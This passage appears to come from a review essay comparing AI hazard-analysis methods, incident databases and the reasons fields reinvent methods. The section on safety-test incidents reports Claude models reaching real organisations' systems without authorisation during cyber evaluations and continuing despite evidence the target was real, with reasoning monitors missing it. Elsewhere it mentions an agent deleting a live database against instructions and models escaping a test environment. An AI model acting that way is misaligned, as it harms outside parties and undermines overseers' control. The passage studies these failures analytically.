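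The two approaches are also more alike than these claims suggest. The grid behind AHA! comes from an older tool for considering the ethics of biotechnology in food production. In both AHA! and the assisted version of STPA, a language model first lists the people a system might affect. Only the later steps differ, with AHA! used to work out how each error might hurt each group, and STPA used to work out who controls what and how the commands could go wrong. Researchers could isolate the effect of these later steps on the hazards found by giving two teams the same list of affected people and having each team continue with a different method.

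Researchers could also adapt the Farsight study to compare Farsight with FMEA. They could keep its tasks and time limits but replace the guide with an FMEA worksheet, after a couple of hours' training like that in the Stuttgart experiment. They would need better judges than the original raters, perhaps people who operate or depend on the systems. Simple text tools would probably favour Farsight, because they have many possible uses but few parts for FMEA to examine. A fair trial should therefore include at least one system with several connected components, such as the sepsis alarm or a booking agent.

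## Whether risk lists match the AI failures that have occurred

User studies can show that people list more harms when they have a tool, but not whether those harms happen. Records of past failures offer a partial check. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared such records with the risks that developers and researchers write about. Some members of that team also built RiskRAG.

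### Developers, researchers and the news

The risks listed by developers come from nearly 460,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. The risks listed by researchers are the 967 entries in the MIT repository at the time, by Rao and colleagues' count. The harms come from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors group news reports about the same event. The team sorted all three sets into the repository's seven domains. The table combines the domain for discrimination and toxicity with the one for failures of the AI system itself.

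| Domain | Incidents | Researchers | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, toxicity and system failures | 51% | About 40% | 81% |
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | Under 2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 2% | 7% | Under 1% |

Developers write mostly about bias (44%) and models that don't work well (37%). These concerns are reasonable, since the two domains account for half of the incidents. Researchers write far more about effects on society. The team concludes that both groups tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation.

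The figures for developers include copied text, so they need some care. The cards contain 37,401 mentions of risks but only 2,863 distinct ones, or about 13 mentions each. If a popular model's card lists bias as a risk and a thousand people copy the card for their own versions, those copies add a thousand mentions. The team kept the copies because the other two sources also contain repetition.

Only about 2% of cards name any risks. Just 14% have a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contain nothing substantive, usually because the developer left the template's request for details unanswered.

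The gap between the researchers' risks and the incidents may also come partly from how they were coded. The language model GPT-4o sorted the incidents, while MIT's team labeled the researchers' risks by hand. When Rao and colleagues tried GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it matched the human labels 83% of the time. It assigned 32 risks that people had placed elsewhere to malicious use, and 26 to misinformation. Those 32 risks are about 3% of the repository. Some errors will have gone the other way, and many of these risks could fit either domain, as the team points out. But the gap for malicious use is only five percentage points, which is too small to support much of a conclusion.

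### Shares and coverage

Even if the difference in share is accurate, it does not show that researchers missed a risk. Malicious use makes up 17% of the 967 entries (about 164) and 22% of the 869 incidents (about 191). Researchers have evidently considered malicious use, and one good entry on fraud with cloned voices could cover a hundred incidents.

A list with one entry in each of the seven domains would have a 14% share in every domain. Compared with the incidents, it would seem to neglect malicious use and exaggerate overreliance, even though it includes both. A list could also match the incidents' 22% share for malicious use with entries only about biological weapons. It would then contain nothing about fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which account for 15% of the incidents.

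To find missed risks, researchers would have to check each incident for a matching entry written before it happened. They would also need a rule for how specific an entry must be. One card for a video-generation model includes the warning that it "outputs realistic faces". This is relevant to the deepfake videos that criminals used to defraud immigrants in Canada, but Rao and colleagues rightly object that it is too vague to help anyone prevent them. Whether the fraud counts as covered would therefore depend on how strict the rule is.

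### Harms that seldom become news

Researchers' attention and actual incidents differ most on socioeconomic and environmental harm, at 18% and 4% respectively. Rao and colleagues see the researchers' attention as forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly, are hard to trace and rarely make the news. This is plausible, but the incident data can't confirm it, since the same gap would appear if researchers had exaggerated these risks.

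News-based databases would under-record slow harms in either case. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues point out in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) that the AI Incident Database and a similar collection, AIAAIC, define an incident as a single event. If the sepsis alarm missed an infant one night and a newspaper reported it, the case could enter either database. But there would be no single event to record if doctors who relied on the alarm slowly became worse at recognising sepsis themselves.

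The filtering is easiest to see in *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a much larger dataset built by using language models to search hundreds of millions of news articles in English and Chinese. The team found about 777,000 reports concerned with AI risks, but treated only 265,000 as reports of incidents. To qualify, a report had to identify who was involved, an AI system, a type of event, and a time or place. The team needed these details to tell whether two articles described the same event, but requiring them might well exclude an article about illustrators losing work over several years.

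Incident collections also differ. In RiskNet, 18% of incidents fall under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 9% under security weaknesses in AI systems. In the data that Rao and colleagues used, security weaknesses account for 1% of incidents, and cyberattacks and weapons for almost none, since nearly all the malicious use is fraud and disinformation. RiskNet includes more recent events and much more Chinese news, and its software was only moderately accurate at assigning these narrower categories. Researchers who compared their risk list with RiskNet instead of the AI Incident Database could easily reach different conclusions about which risks the list neglects.

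### What lists built from incidents add

Another approach is to start from existing lists and see what must be added to cover actual incidents. Li and colleagues did this with 499 incidents involving generative AI. Their taxonomy is one of the incident-based ones that the MIT team added in December 2025. Of its 41 kinds of harm, only one was new, which they call overburdening ecosystems. For example, several magazines closed their online submission pages because they received so many poor AI-generated stories.

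By this measure, the earlier lists of harms did well. However, the coders began with existing categories, which made this result more likely, as it does in the MIT repository. Li and colleagues also recorded at most two harms per incident and assumed the worst outcome when it was unclear from a report.

The researchers started from a taxonomy of AI failures by Raji and colleagues, which concentrates on engineering, but had to add causes because many incidents arose from the way people used a system. These use-related failures were the most common kind, with 301 occurrences, 198 of them malicious use. There were 118 failures in development and evaluation, 112 in design and nine in release.

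In most of the malicious cases, someone used a generator to impersonate another person, and the generator worked as designed. An FMEA that listed only the generator's malfunctions would leave these cases out. Most of the victims had never used the system, so an STPA team that asked only customers what they could lose would also miss the harm to these victims.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses to AI incidents. They began with a taxonomy of 23 kinds of mitigation that another MIT project had drawn from 13 published frameworks. They then used a language model to extract responses from news articles about 9,705 database entries, and it found responses for about 6,900 entries. To classify these responses, the team added four categories and nine subcategories to the taxonomy. In each database, between 77% and 81% of the classified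 entries had a response in at least one of the new subcategories.

These percentages make the original taxonomy look more incomplete than it was. The team itself describes the most common addition, investigating an incident, as a finer division of existing entries. Three of the four new categories (legal action, financial measures and denial) do cover something different. But the original taxonomy lists steps an organisation can plan to reduce risk, which excludes being sued. Newspapers also report lawsuits more readily than engineering repairs. The study shows that a list drawn from literature can omit much of what happens in practice, but it concerns responses and does not show that any risks were missing.

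### Agents, near misses and disagreement between coders

The mismatch is clearest for AI agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of agent-related events and vulnerabilities that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. It separates harm that occurred from demonstrations that harm could occur, and only 184 records (38%) involve actual harm. Most of the rest are reports from security researchers.

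An agent failed without any attacker in 92 of the records, and 87 of these failures caused harm. In July 2025, for example, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. The team compared its records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every test case, an attacker has planted instructions in material the agent reads, so an agent could pass all of them and still delete a database when no attacker is involved.

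The tests leave out this type of failure entirely, rather than covering it in a different proportion. But this is only one set of tests, designed for a particular kind of attack, and other tests may cover what it misses. The registry can't show whether better safeguards would have helped, because the sources for 390 of its 487 records don't describe how safeguards performed. Its authors disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

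Many near misses never reach any database. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that definitions differ on whether an event without harm counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses, while the European Union's AI Act requires companies to report only serious incidents in which harm has occurred. Long-established high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, but AI has no widely adopted system for this. The gap matters for judging risk lists because a near miss can confirm that a hazard is real before anybody is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether lists of possible risks can be adapted to classify actual incidents.

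Any such comparison depends on people applying the labels consistently. In the study of responses, two people independently labelled 300 records, with up to five labels for each. They chose identical sets for only 27% of the records, but exact matches are a demanding standard, and their agreement after correcting for chance was 0.76 out of 1. The coders for RiskNet scored 0.74, but they were correcting labels that a language model had drafted, which probably brought their answers closer together. Kumar and colleagues give no figure because their second reviewer could see the first person's labels. Coders therefore seem to agree fairly well about what kind of event occurred, and much better than raters agreed about the severity of the harms from Farsight.

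### Four incidents during safety tests

Anthropic has described a case from 2026 in enough detail that we can ask what particular methods might have revealed. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident and published a longer assessment.

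In each test, the model had to find secret information on a fictional target's computer. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the contractor that built the tests knew this. The models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. They reached real organisations' systems and continued the exercise there.

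No news-based database would have contained these incidents if Anthropic had not looked for them. The two organisations it had reached by the end of July had not noticed them. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed that some of its own models had broken out of a test environment.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed within two months. In July, it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought it had relied too much on those statements, and identified two forms of misalignment: reasoning biased towards the conclusion that nothing was real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Coders using the MIT repository's causal categories would probably have recorded a human cause in July and at least partly an AI cause in September,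 so two coders could have agreed completely on the July account and both been wrong.

The open connection is the ordinary part of the case, because people assumed that a barrier was in place and did not check it. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the incidents as a problem with the supply of evaluations, because one contractor built all four tests. A factory has much the same problem if it never checks whether a contractor has locked out a machine.

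The newer part is how the models dealt with evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, whose actions affected 15 outside systems. Other copies of the model were much more likely to conclude that the system was real when researchers showed them individual pieces of what it had seen, without the earlier context. When the researchers reran the incident with stronger hints that it was not a simulation, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

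Anthropic regards these as severe cases of problems it had already described in milder forms, so the risk was on a list. But its testers had never tried an exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that could not be solved within its intended limits. Like the broad entries in a taxonomy, the earlier descriptions covered the failure but did not help anyone find the situation that would produce it.

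### What three methods might have prompted

The table illustrates questions that analysts might have asked before the tests, but knowledge of what happened inevitably influenced which ones it includes.

| Method | The open connection | The model's disregard of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Could the isolation be missing, and who would notice? | Probably nothing, unless the list of failures includes "acts against a system outside the exercise" |
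| STPA | When is it unsafe to start a test, and how do the people who start it know that the environment is sealed? | Why might the model go on treating a real system as part of the exercise? |
| Capability-threshold policy | Nothing directly, unless the policy covers test environments | Could the model carry out serious cyberattacks, and which safeguards would it then need? |

FMEA suits the ordinary part of the failure well, because the isolation is a component with a clear function. Analysts would also list the fictional target and ask what happens if it is offline. They would readily see that the test is wasted, but only someone familiar with AI agents would add that the model may look for another way to finish the task, and perhaps another target. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task is solvable.

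STPA would probably have led analysts to notice that Anthropic and its contractor both believed the environment was sealed and got no feedback to correct them while the tests ran. The analysts could also have treated the model as a controller with a mistaken picture of its surroundings, which came partly from its instructions. That might have suggested another of Anthropic's new rules, which is to tell the model that it should not use the internet rather than that it can't. However, STPA could not have predicted how much evidence the model would need before it revised that picture. Finding that out took experiments on the model.

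A capability-threshold policy is the least helpful here because the model is already in the test environment by the time developers learn whether it has crossed a threshold. The policy does give them a reason to expect that the model could be dangerous. An analyst who took that possibility seriously might have asked what would contain the model during the test, and a company could add that question to its policy.

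The newer part of the failure can also weaken an ordinary remedy, which is to add a second barrier such as a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards and looks for reckless behaviour. When Anthropic ran such monitors on the records, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because, after reading the model's reasoning, they also classified the environment as simulated. The two barriers were not independent, just as a doctor can be less watchful when a sepsis alarm is silent. The cyberattack filters on Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic has released, would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth.

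Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. If so, poor isolation is enough to explain how they became possible, but it won't explain every incident. When Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the UK AI Security Institute's test, the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Checking that the connection was closed would not have helped, and safety depended much more on how the model behaved.

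### Hindsight

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how easily it could have been foreseen, which psychologists call hindsight bias. This is a problem for every claim that a method would have caught a past failure, including those in the table. "The isolation is missing" now seems an obvious hazard to list, but before the incidents it would have been one entry among many, about tests that Anthropic had been running since early 2025 without any known escape.

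A team could also have written the line down and not acted on it. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs and found incidents in six, or about one in 23,500. On the FMEA scale in the sepsis example, anything that rare scores 1 out of 5 for occurrence, the lowest score. Even with the worst possible scores for severity and detectability, the risk priority number would be 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, below the 40 for the sepsis model's false alarms. A team that rated how often contractors misconfigure a test environment, instead of how often harm follows, might have calculated a higher number, but nobody had measured how often that happens either.

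Analysts who don't know the outcome can give better evidence, as did the teams that examined a cooling system without being told about its past incidents. These four AI incidents are now too well known for such a test. But Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own test environments that models had used without compromising any outside system. It could describe those environments, along with sound ones, to groups of analysts who had not heard about the faults. If each group used a different method, Anthropic could count how many faults each group found and how many sound environments it wrongly flagged.

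## Why fields reinvent methods

Nobody has yet shown that AI-specific frameworks find failures that adapted older methods miss, so their developers must have had other reasons for writing them. Some probably judged, without testing them, that the older methods would not fit. Others may never have heard of those methods, or may have gained something by publishing a new one. Most research on these explanations comes from outside AI, including psychology, diabetes research and industrial laboratories, and the evidence from AI is thinner.

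### What practitioners thought of FMEA and STPA

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence from AI companies. It draws on interviews in the summer of 2022 with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Only two were engineers, and the rest were researchers, advisers and managers. The interviewer explained FMEA with the example of a car tyre and STPA with that of a new surgical technique. Each explanation took about five minutes, and ten minutes of discussion followed.

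None of the participants had expertise in safety engineering. Many knew processes similar to FMEA, and a few noticed that FMEA resembled exercises their teams already used to imagine what could go wrong. They were less familiar with STPA. For their own assessments, they read about related technologies, brainstormed best and worst cases, and worked through questions their companies had written.

They liked both methods, mainly for the structure. They thought FMEA's ordered steps were a good way to organise the brainstorming. Several people liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and what they could lose, and one praised the "quadrant logic" of its four forms of unsafe control action.

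Some of the participants' doubts were about the methods. They did not see how to divide a large model into functions, or how either FMEA or STPA would work for a system with no defined use. One researcher said nobody could tell whether some risks were 10% or 90% likely, which would make FMEA's ratings guesswork. Other doubts were about their employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and a product manager thought they would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" to do this work. Participants also wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before exploring it.

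These were first impressions, and people may be polite about a method that interests the interviewer. The researchers also used their own contacts and recommendations to recruit people whose job was already to look for risks. An earlier interview study by Martelaro and colleagues, with eight participants, was more negative. It concluded that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning, and it too found that a lack of incentives and the pace of the industry were obstacles.

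Rismani and colleagues recognise that the organisational obstacles would hinder any method. A product team facing a launch deadline has no more time for a new AI framework than for an FMEA. These obstacles help explain why companies do little hazard analysis, but not why people write new methods instead of using the old ones.

### Old tools and new objects

The simplest explanation is that older methods don't fit new kinds of systems. They rely on assumptions, such as that each part has a known function, which may not hold for a new system. If this were the main cause, we would expect new methods to appear where those assumptions fail and to change only the steps that depend on them.

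Psychologists have a similar problem with questionnaires. *Proliferation of measures contributes to advancing psychological science* (Iliescu, Greiff and colleagues, 2024) points out that a test may give valid scores for one language, culture or age group but not for another. Researchers who reword the test for a new group fix a real fault, but they also add a second test to the literature.

PHASE, the adaptation of STPA, fits this pattern well. Rismani and colleagues found that the difficulties for STPA varied in degree across their three systems, which differ in opacity, autonomy and complexity. Experiments on whether a model recognises that it is being tested also fit the pattern.

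FMEA's poor fit with neural networks is a reason for a few new methods, but it doesn't explain why the MIT repository contains 74 taxonomies, because those were never substitutes for FMEA. Justifying a new taxonomy would require evidence that the earlier ones didn't fit, but the newer ones mostly cover the same areas of risk.

People can also claim that an older method doesn't fit AI systems without trying it. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA and found that most of it worked. Their result may not be typical, though, because people who try an old method on an AI system and find that it doesn't work have little reason to publish.

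### Separate literatures

People also reinvent methods because they don't know that the methods exist. In 1994, the nutrition scholar Mary Tai published a way to calculate the area under a curve of blood glucose, which doctors use to see how a patient's body handles sugar. Suppose a patient's glucose is 5 units at the start, 8 after 30 minutes, 7 after 60 and 5 after 120. Joining the points with straight lines divides the area into three strips. The area of each is its average height times its width:

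(5 + 8) ÷ 2 × 30 + (8 + 7) ÷ 2 × 30 + (7 + 5) ÷ 2 × 60 = 195 + 225 + 360 = 780

This is the trapezoidal rule, which students learn in introductory calculus and Babylonian astronomers used before 50 BCE. Neither the reviewers nor the journal's editors recognized it. After other scholars wrote in to object, Tai replied that she had worked out the method independently in 1981, in a session with her statistical adviser.

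A diabetes researcher looking for "total area under a glucose curve" might not find a mathematics book that calls the same calculation "numerical integration". Psychologists call this kind of mistake the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two things are different because they have different names. The jingle fallacy is assuming that different things are the same because they share a name. *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes* (Elson, Hussey and colleagues, 2023) counted 19 different tests called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 called "self-efficacy scale".

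Both fallacies are easy to commit with AI risk. Someone who searches for "hazards" may miss a catalogue of "risk sources", and someone who searches for "frameworks" will find checklists, company policies and taxonomies together. *Beyond redundancy* contrasts two ways of detecting duplicate questionnaires in psychology, which are to check whether people's answers to them rise and fall together, or to use software to compare the meaning of their texts. Comparing texts is much easier for AI frameworks, because the first method would need data on the hazards that users of each framework find in the same system, and hardly anyone has collected those data.

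A field can also forget its own earlier work. Gans (1992) called the failure of normal social science to accumulate knowledge "sociological amnesia." If such forgetting is common, better links between fields won't be enough to stop reinvention, because researchers will also repeat work from their own field.

Two studies have measured how separate the literatures on AI safety and AI ethics are. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers published up to July 2025 and found that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. It classed 95% of all the papers as disengaged, meaning they did not discuss the other field's positions in any substance. A language model did the scoring. Its chance-corrected agreement with the researchers' own engagement scores was at first only 0.48. Agreement rose to 0.68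 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their scores, so the second figure is less independent.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers work on some of the same problems. Ethics researchers have developed audits and model cards, for example, while safety researchers have developed safety cases and risk assessment frameworks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that working in parallel can lead researchers in one field to rediscover the other's tools, but they did not count how often this happens. The lack of a reference to the other field is weak evidence that a paper repeats its work, because a paper about the inner workings of a neural network may have no reason to mention fairness in hiring.

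Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within safety or within ethics, compared with about 50% if researchers had chosen partners at random.

However, 51% of the authors with at least two papers had worked on both subjects, and the 83.1% figure seems to give these mixed authors no category of their own. Safety authors have 73.5% of their collaborations within safety, and ethics authors have 68.2% within ethics. These two percentages combine to give exactly 83.1% if every other collaboration is directly between safety and ethics, so the calculation must either leave out mixed authors or assign each of them to one side. Ideas can probably pass between the fields in more ways than the 83.1% suggests, though Roytburg and Miller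 also found that 5% of the papers account for over 85% of the connections between the two groups.

Neither study counted references to safety engineering, though that count would be the most useful number here. Rismani and colleagues describe the AI community as slow to take up that field's established practices. This is plausible, but the slowness could reflect reluctance as much as ignorance. Ignorance has been a weaker excuse since 2023, when Koessler and Schuett reviewed techniques from other industries.

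### Credit for new names

Researchers who name a method can expect a citation from everyone who uses it, but they get credit for only one study when they test somebody else's. If this difference affects what researchers work on, a field should end up with many named methods, few comparisons between them and little reuse.

Psychology is similar. Elson and colleagues found that researchers use most psychological measures only once or twice. The team compares measures to toothbrushes, because no self-respecting psychologist wants to use anyone else's. *A Fragmented Field*, a later study of databases covering 30 years, reports that thousands of new measures and constructs (the qualities psychologists try to measure) appear every year and that the field is becoming more fragmented. *Read My Lips No New Constructs* (2025) reports that the number of constructs in the psychology of work has more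 than doubled since 2013.

Elson and colleagues believe that measures multiply because researchers promote their own brands and because existing measures are hard to find in such a large literature. Their counts can't show which cause matters more. Seven measures, however, including the PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression, each appear in more than 10,000 studies, and nearly all widely used tests come from clinical psychology. Perhaps clinicians' need to compare scores between patients and hospitals outweighs the reward for inventing a new test.

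Berman and colleagues found a similar shortage of effectiveness tests in the literature on AI tools. New methods make the shortage worse because each one adds more pairs to compare. Xia and colleagues found 13 assessment procedures. Comparing every pair would take 78 comparisons, and a fourteenth procedure would add 13 more. Comparing every pair of the 74 taxonomies would take 2,701.

Academic credit can't be the whole explanation, because government bodies issued nine of the 16 assessment frameworks that Xia and colleagues mapped, and civil servants don't build careers on citations. Governments might want a different kind of credit, such as for acting first, but if any benefit counts as credit, the explanation would fit every framework, so it wouldn't predict anything.

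### Professions and their problems

The sociologist Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for control over kinds of work. A profession claims that it can diagnose a problem, reason about it and treat it. How the problem is defined largely decides whose treatment people will want. A hospital needs a data scientist if its late sepsis warnings come from a modelling error, but it needs someone who studies how people work together if they come from poor communication between shifts.

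On this view, we should expect each profession that becomes involved with AI to produce a framework centred on its own skills. The interviews contain some evidence of this. A product manager said that sociologists tend to think in terms of harm and engineers in terms of failure. Engineers preferred solutions that retrain or filter a model, whereas ethicists, social scientists and designers preferred changes to policy, education or the way people use the product.

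Open hostility between AI ethics and AI safety is rare in the research literature. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 32 papers as radical confrontation, in which authors try to discredit the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this. *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026) argues that the perceived contest between the two fields for a fixed pool of attention and resources rests mostly on misunderstandings. But Abbott expected professions to compete in workplaces, in law and for public opinion, so the shortage of hostile papers is only weak evidence against his theory.

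Habit is a serious alternative to this explanation. An engineer may choose a technical solution because it is the kind she knows how to build, without wanting to keep anyone else out. In the interviews, one computer scientist described leaning towards algorithmic solutions but deferring to others when a problem called for policy or public involvement. Someone defending a territory would be less likely to say that.

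### Fashion and closed teams

Organisations may also want a method because it is new. In the 1990s, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson argued that managers need to appear rational and up to date, and that consultants, business schools and the business press compete to supply techniques that look like progress. If he is right, techniques should become popular and then fade without anyone learning much about whether they work.

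The psychologist Sayeedul Islam suggests in a commentary that a new label might appeal partly because people love stories, and a new construct comes with a story about a current problem rather than a past one. The two problems may overlap a great deal. This explanation is a proposal rather than a finding, but a manager could plausibly approve an "agentic AI risk framework" and ignore a method known for its use on missiles.

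The number of new taxonomies in the MIT repository fell after 2023, perhaps because a fashion passed or because of how the team collected them. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 also gave people a good reason, apart from fashion, to start writing about AI risks in 2023. More importantly, Abrahamson's theory is about which techniques organisations adopt, while the repository records only what people published.

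Other teams may reject a method because it came from outside, which engineers call the not-invented-here syndrome. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, describe it as a long-standing group's belief that it has a monopoly on knowledge of its subject. They studied 50 project groups in a large research laboratory. According to the published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), performance rose until members had been together for about a year and a half, held steady for a time, and had declined noticeably by five years. Reduced communication among members and with important outside sources best explained the decline.

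That result supports a narrower claim than the syndrome's name suggests. A group can lose touch with outsiders without looking down on them, because its members are busy or already know whom to ask. The study also suggests the problem should be worst in old, stable teams, while many AI safety teams are quite new.

Evidence from AI is mixed. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study of co-authorship in 200 AI safety papers, found the leading companies "surprisingly insular", though a reader objected that the papers were a narrow sample, chosen from one circle's favourites. But two cases don't fit a general refusal to learn from others. Google adopted STPA from MIT for its computer services, and the people whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed welcomed both outside methods.

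### Laws that ask for documents

Some organisations write frameworks because they are required to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers of frontier AI publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027 for developers with annual revenue over $500 million, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. A similar Illinois law also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, beginning in 2028.

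Laws of this kind directly increase the number of frameworks, since if ten developers must each publish their own, there will be at least ten, even if everyone agrees that one would be enough. Demand can also be informal. Tai said that her colleagues were already using "Tai's formula" and asked her to publish it because they wanted a formal source to cite. In the interviews, a programme manager described teams that had to make decisions without guidance and worried, "If I'm wrong, am I liable?" A published framework would at least give such a team something to cite in defence of its decisions.

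The timing shows that these state laws did not start the growth. Google published the first edition of its frontier framework in 2024, and all the taxonomies in the MIT repository date from before SB 53 took effect. Some authors may have been preparing for laws they expected, or hoping to influence them. But the laws can hardly explain a university's list of risks, since universities are not subject to them.

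A developer that must publish a framework can still use an existing method. It could analyse its safeguards with FMEA, or a model's dangerous uses with STPA, and describe the results in the required document. The duty to publish therefore doesn't fully explain why developers seldom do this. There must be another cause as well, such as a poor fit between these methods and AI, or developers' unfamiliarity with them.

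### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Several of these explanations predict the same thing, so a long list of frameworks with few tests cannot show which of them is right.

| Explanations | What both predict | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate literatures; not-invented-here | New frameworks do not cite hazard analysis | Whether authors use an older method once somebody has shown it to them |
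| Mismatch; professional competition | Authors argue that older tools do not fit | Whether the new parts find additional hazards in a trial run by outsiders |
| Credit; fashion | Many new names and few tests | Whether methods gain many users and then lose them, or never have many |
| Credit; legal demand | Frameworks multiply | Who writes them, and whether the number jumps when a law takes effect |

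The interviews are relevant to the first row of the table. People who knew little about STPA became interested once they heard about it, which supports separate literatures as the explanation more than reluctance to adopt methods from outside the field. But interest after five minutes doesn't show that they would use the method. A follow-up a year later could have asked the same 30 people whether they had tried either method and, if not, what had stopped them.

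No one has run the trial needed to assess mismatch and professional competition as explanations. An engineer who writes that FMEA can't handle a neural network may be making a correct technical point while also claiming the work for their own field. A trial would show whether the new method is useful, but not the engineer's motive, and the motive doesn't determine whether the point is correct.

Credit and fashion are hard to separate because nobody has counted how many organisations use each AI framework over time, whereas psychologists can look up how often studies use a measure. For the last row, government authorship shows that academic credit cannot explain all of the growth, and the dates of the recent state laws show that those laws cannot either.

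The causes can also combine, as they did in Tai's case. She didn't know the rule's usual name, and her colleagues named it after her and then needed something to cite. Similarly, an AI company might write a framework because a law requires one, give the job to staff who have never heard of STPA, and later present the result at a conference as a new method.

### The case for relearning

Reinvention may be worthwhile despite its drawbacks if it gets people to use a good method. Cook (2010), in *You can be a hero with a simple idea*, defends Tai on these grounds. He accepts that her article was poor scholarship, but thinks it did more good than original articles that nobody reads, because she made a connection that not everyone in her field had made. In her abstract, reproduced in *Scooped … by Newton and Leibniz*, Tai states that other widely used formulas were wrong by a large margin. If so,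 diabetes researchers who switched to hers got better results. The article had more than 500 citations by March 2025, though some of the researchers who cited it would no doubt have used the rule anyway.

The interviews partly support this defence. Participants said that a method has to be simple, and that someone would need to translate the terms of FMEA and STPA for machine learning. A data scientist may learn more from an example about a training set than from one about a car tyre, even if the steps are the same.

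Iliescu and colleagues argue more broadly for variety. Psychologists have written many tests of general mental ability, and the results largely agree. That agreement is good evidence that the tests measure something real, which a single standard test could not have provided. It would be reassuring for the same reason if several AI taxonomies identified the same risks independently, but many taxonomies borrow from earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

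They also argue that researchers' comparisons determine which measures stay in use, and they expect most new ones to disappear quickly or remain reserved for special purposes. The many measures that psychologists used only once or twice could therefore mean that researchers are discarding the weaker ones, but only if somebody compared them. A measure that disappeared because nobody noticed it may have been better than the one that stayed in use.

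The main drawback of reinventing a method is that people don't learn its known faults. Calculus textbooks explain that the trapezoidal rule underestimates the area under a curve where it bends downwards, as it does around a peak. If the patient's glucose had reached 9 units at 45 minutes, between two of the blood samples, including that reading would raise the area from 780 to 802.5. Tai checked her formula against a count of squares on graph paper, which she treated as the true value. One of the critical letters pointed out this mistake.

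An AI team that scores risks by multiplying ratings such as likelihood and severity has reinvented FMEA's risk priority number, including its faults. If the team calls its score an "AI risk index", its members are unlikely to come across the criticism of the risk priority number.

People who adapt a method for a new field can avoid most of this problem by saying where the method comes from. Rismani and colleagues do this with PHASE, so an analyst who gets stuck can turn to the STPA handbook and to people who have used STPA on aircraft. Rismani and colleagues could also test whether PHASE attracts more users by giving it to some teams and the original handbook to others, then counting how many in each group are still doing hazard analyses a year later.

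## How fields have reduced the number of competing methods

A new name can bring an old method to people who would never otherwise have used it, as Tai's formula did. But names accumulate, and when a field has dozens of methods instead of three or four, people use the same word for different things, and a company without a specialist can't easily tell which method suits it. A company can also try several methods and report whichever gives the mildest result.

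The chance that a company can report a misleadingly favourable result rises quickly with the number of methods it can choose from. Suppose a risk is above a company's limit, and each method has a 20% chance of wrongly placing it below. If the methods' errors are independent, a company that tries five and reports only the most favourable result has a 67% chance of appearing to meet its limit.

Variety also has benefits, because different methods miss different hazards, as FMEA and STPA did on the braking system. A field should retire the methods whose findings the others already cover, and identifying those methods requires testing. Checking each of the 74 taxonomies in the MIT repository against the same set of incidents would take 74 comparisons, far fewer than comparing every pair. Specialists in human reliability analysis (HRA) have come closest to testing their methods this way. They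 estimate how likely people are to make a mistake, such as missing an alarm, so that engineers can include the probability in a fault tree.

### A regulator's list

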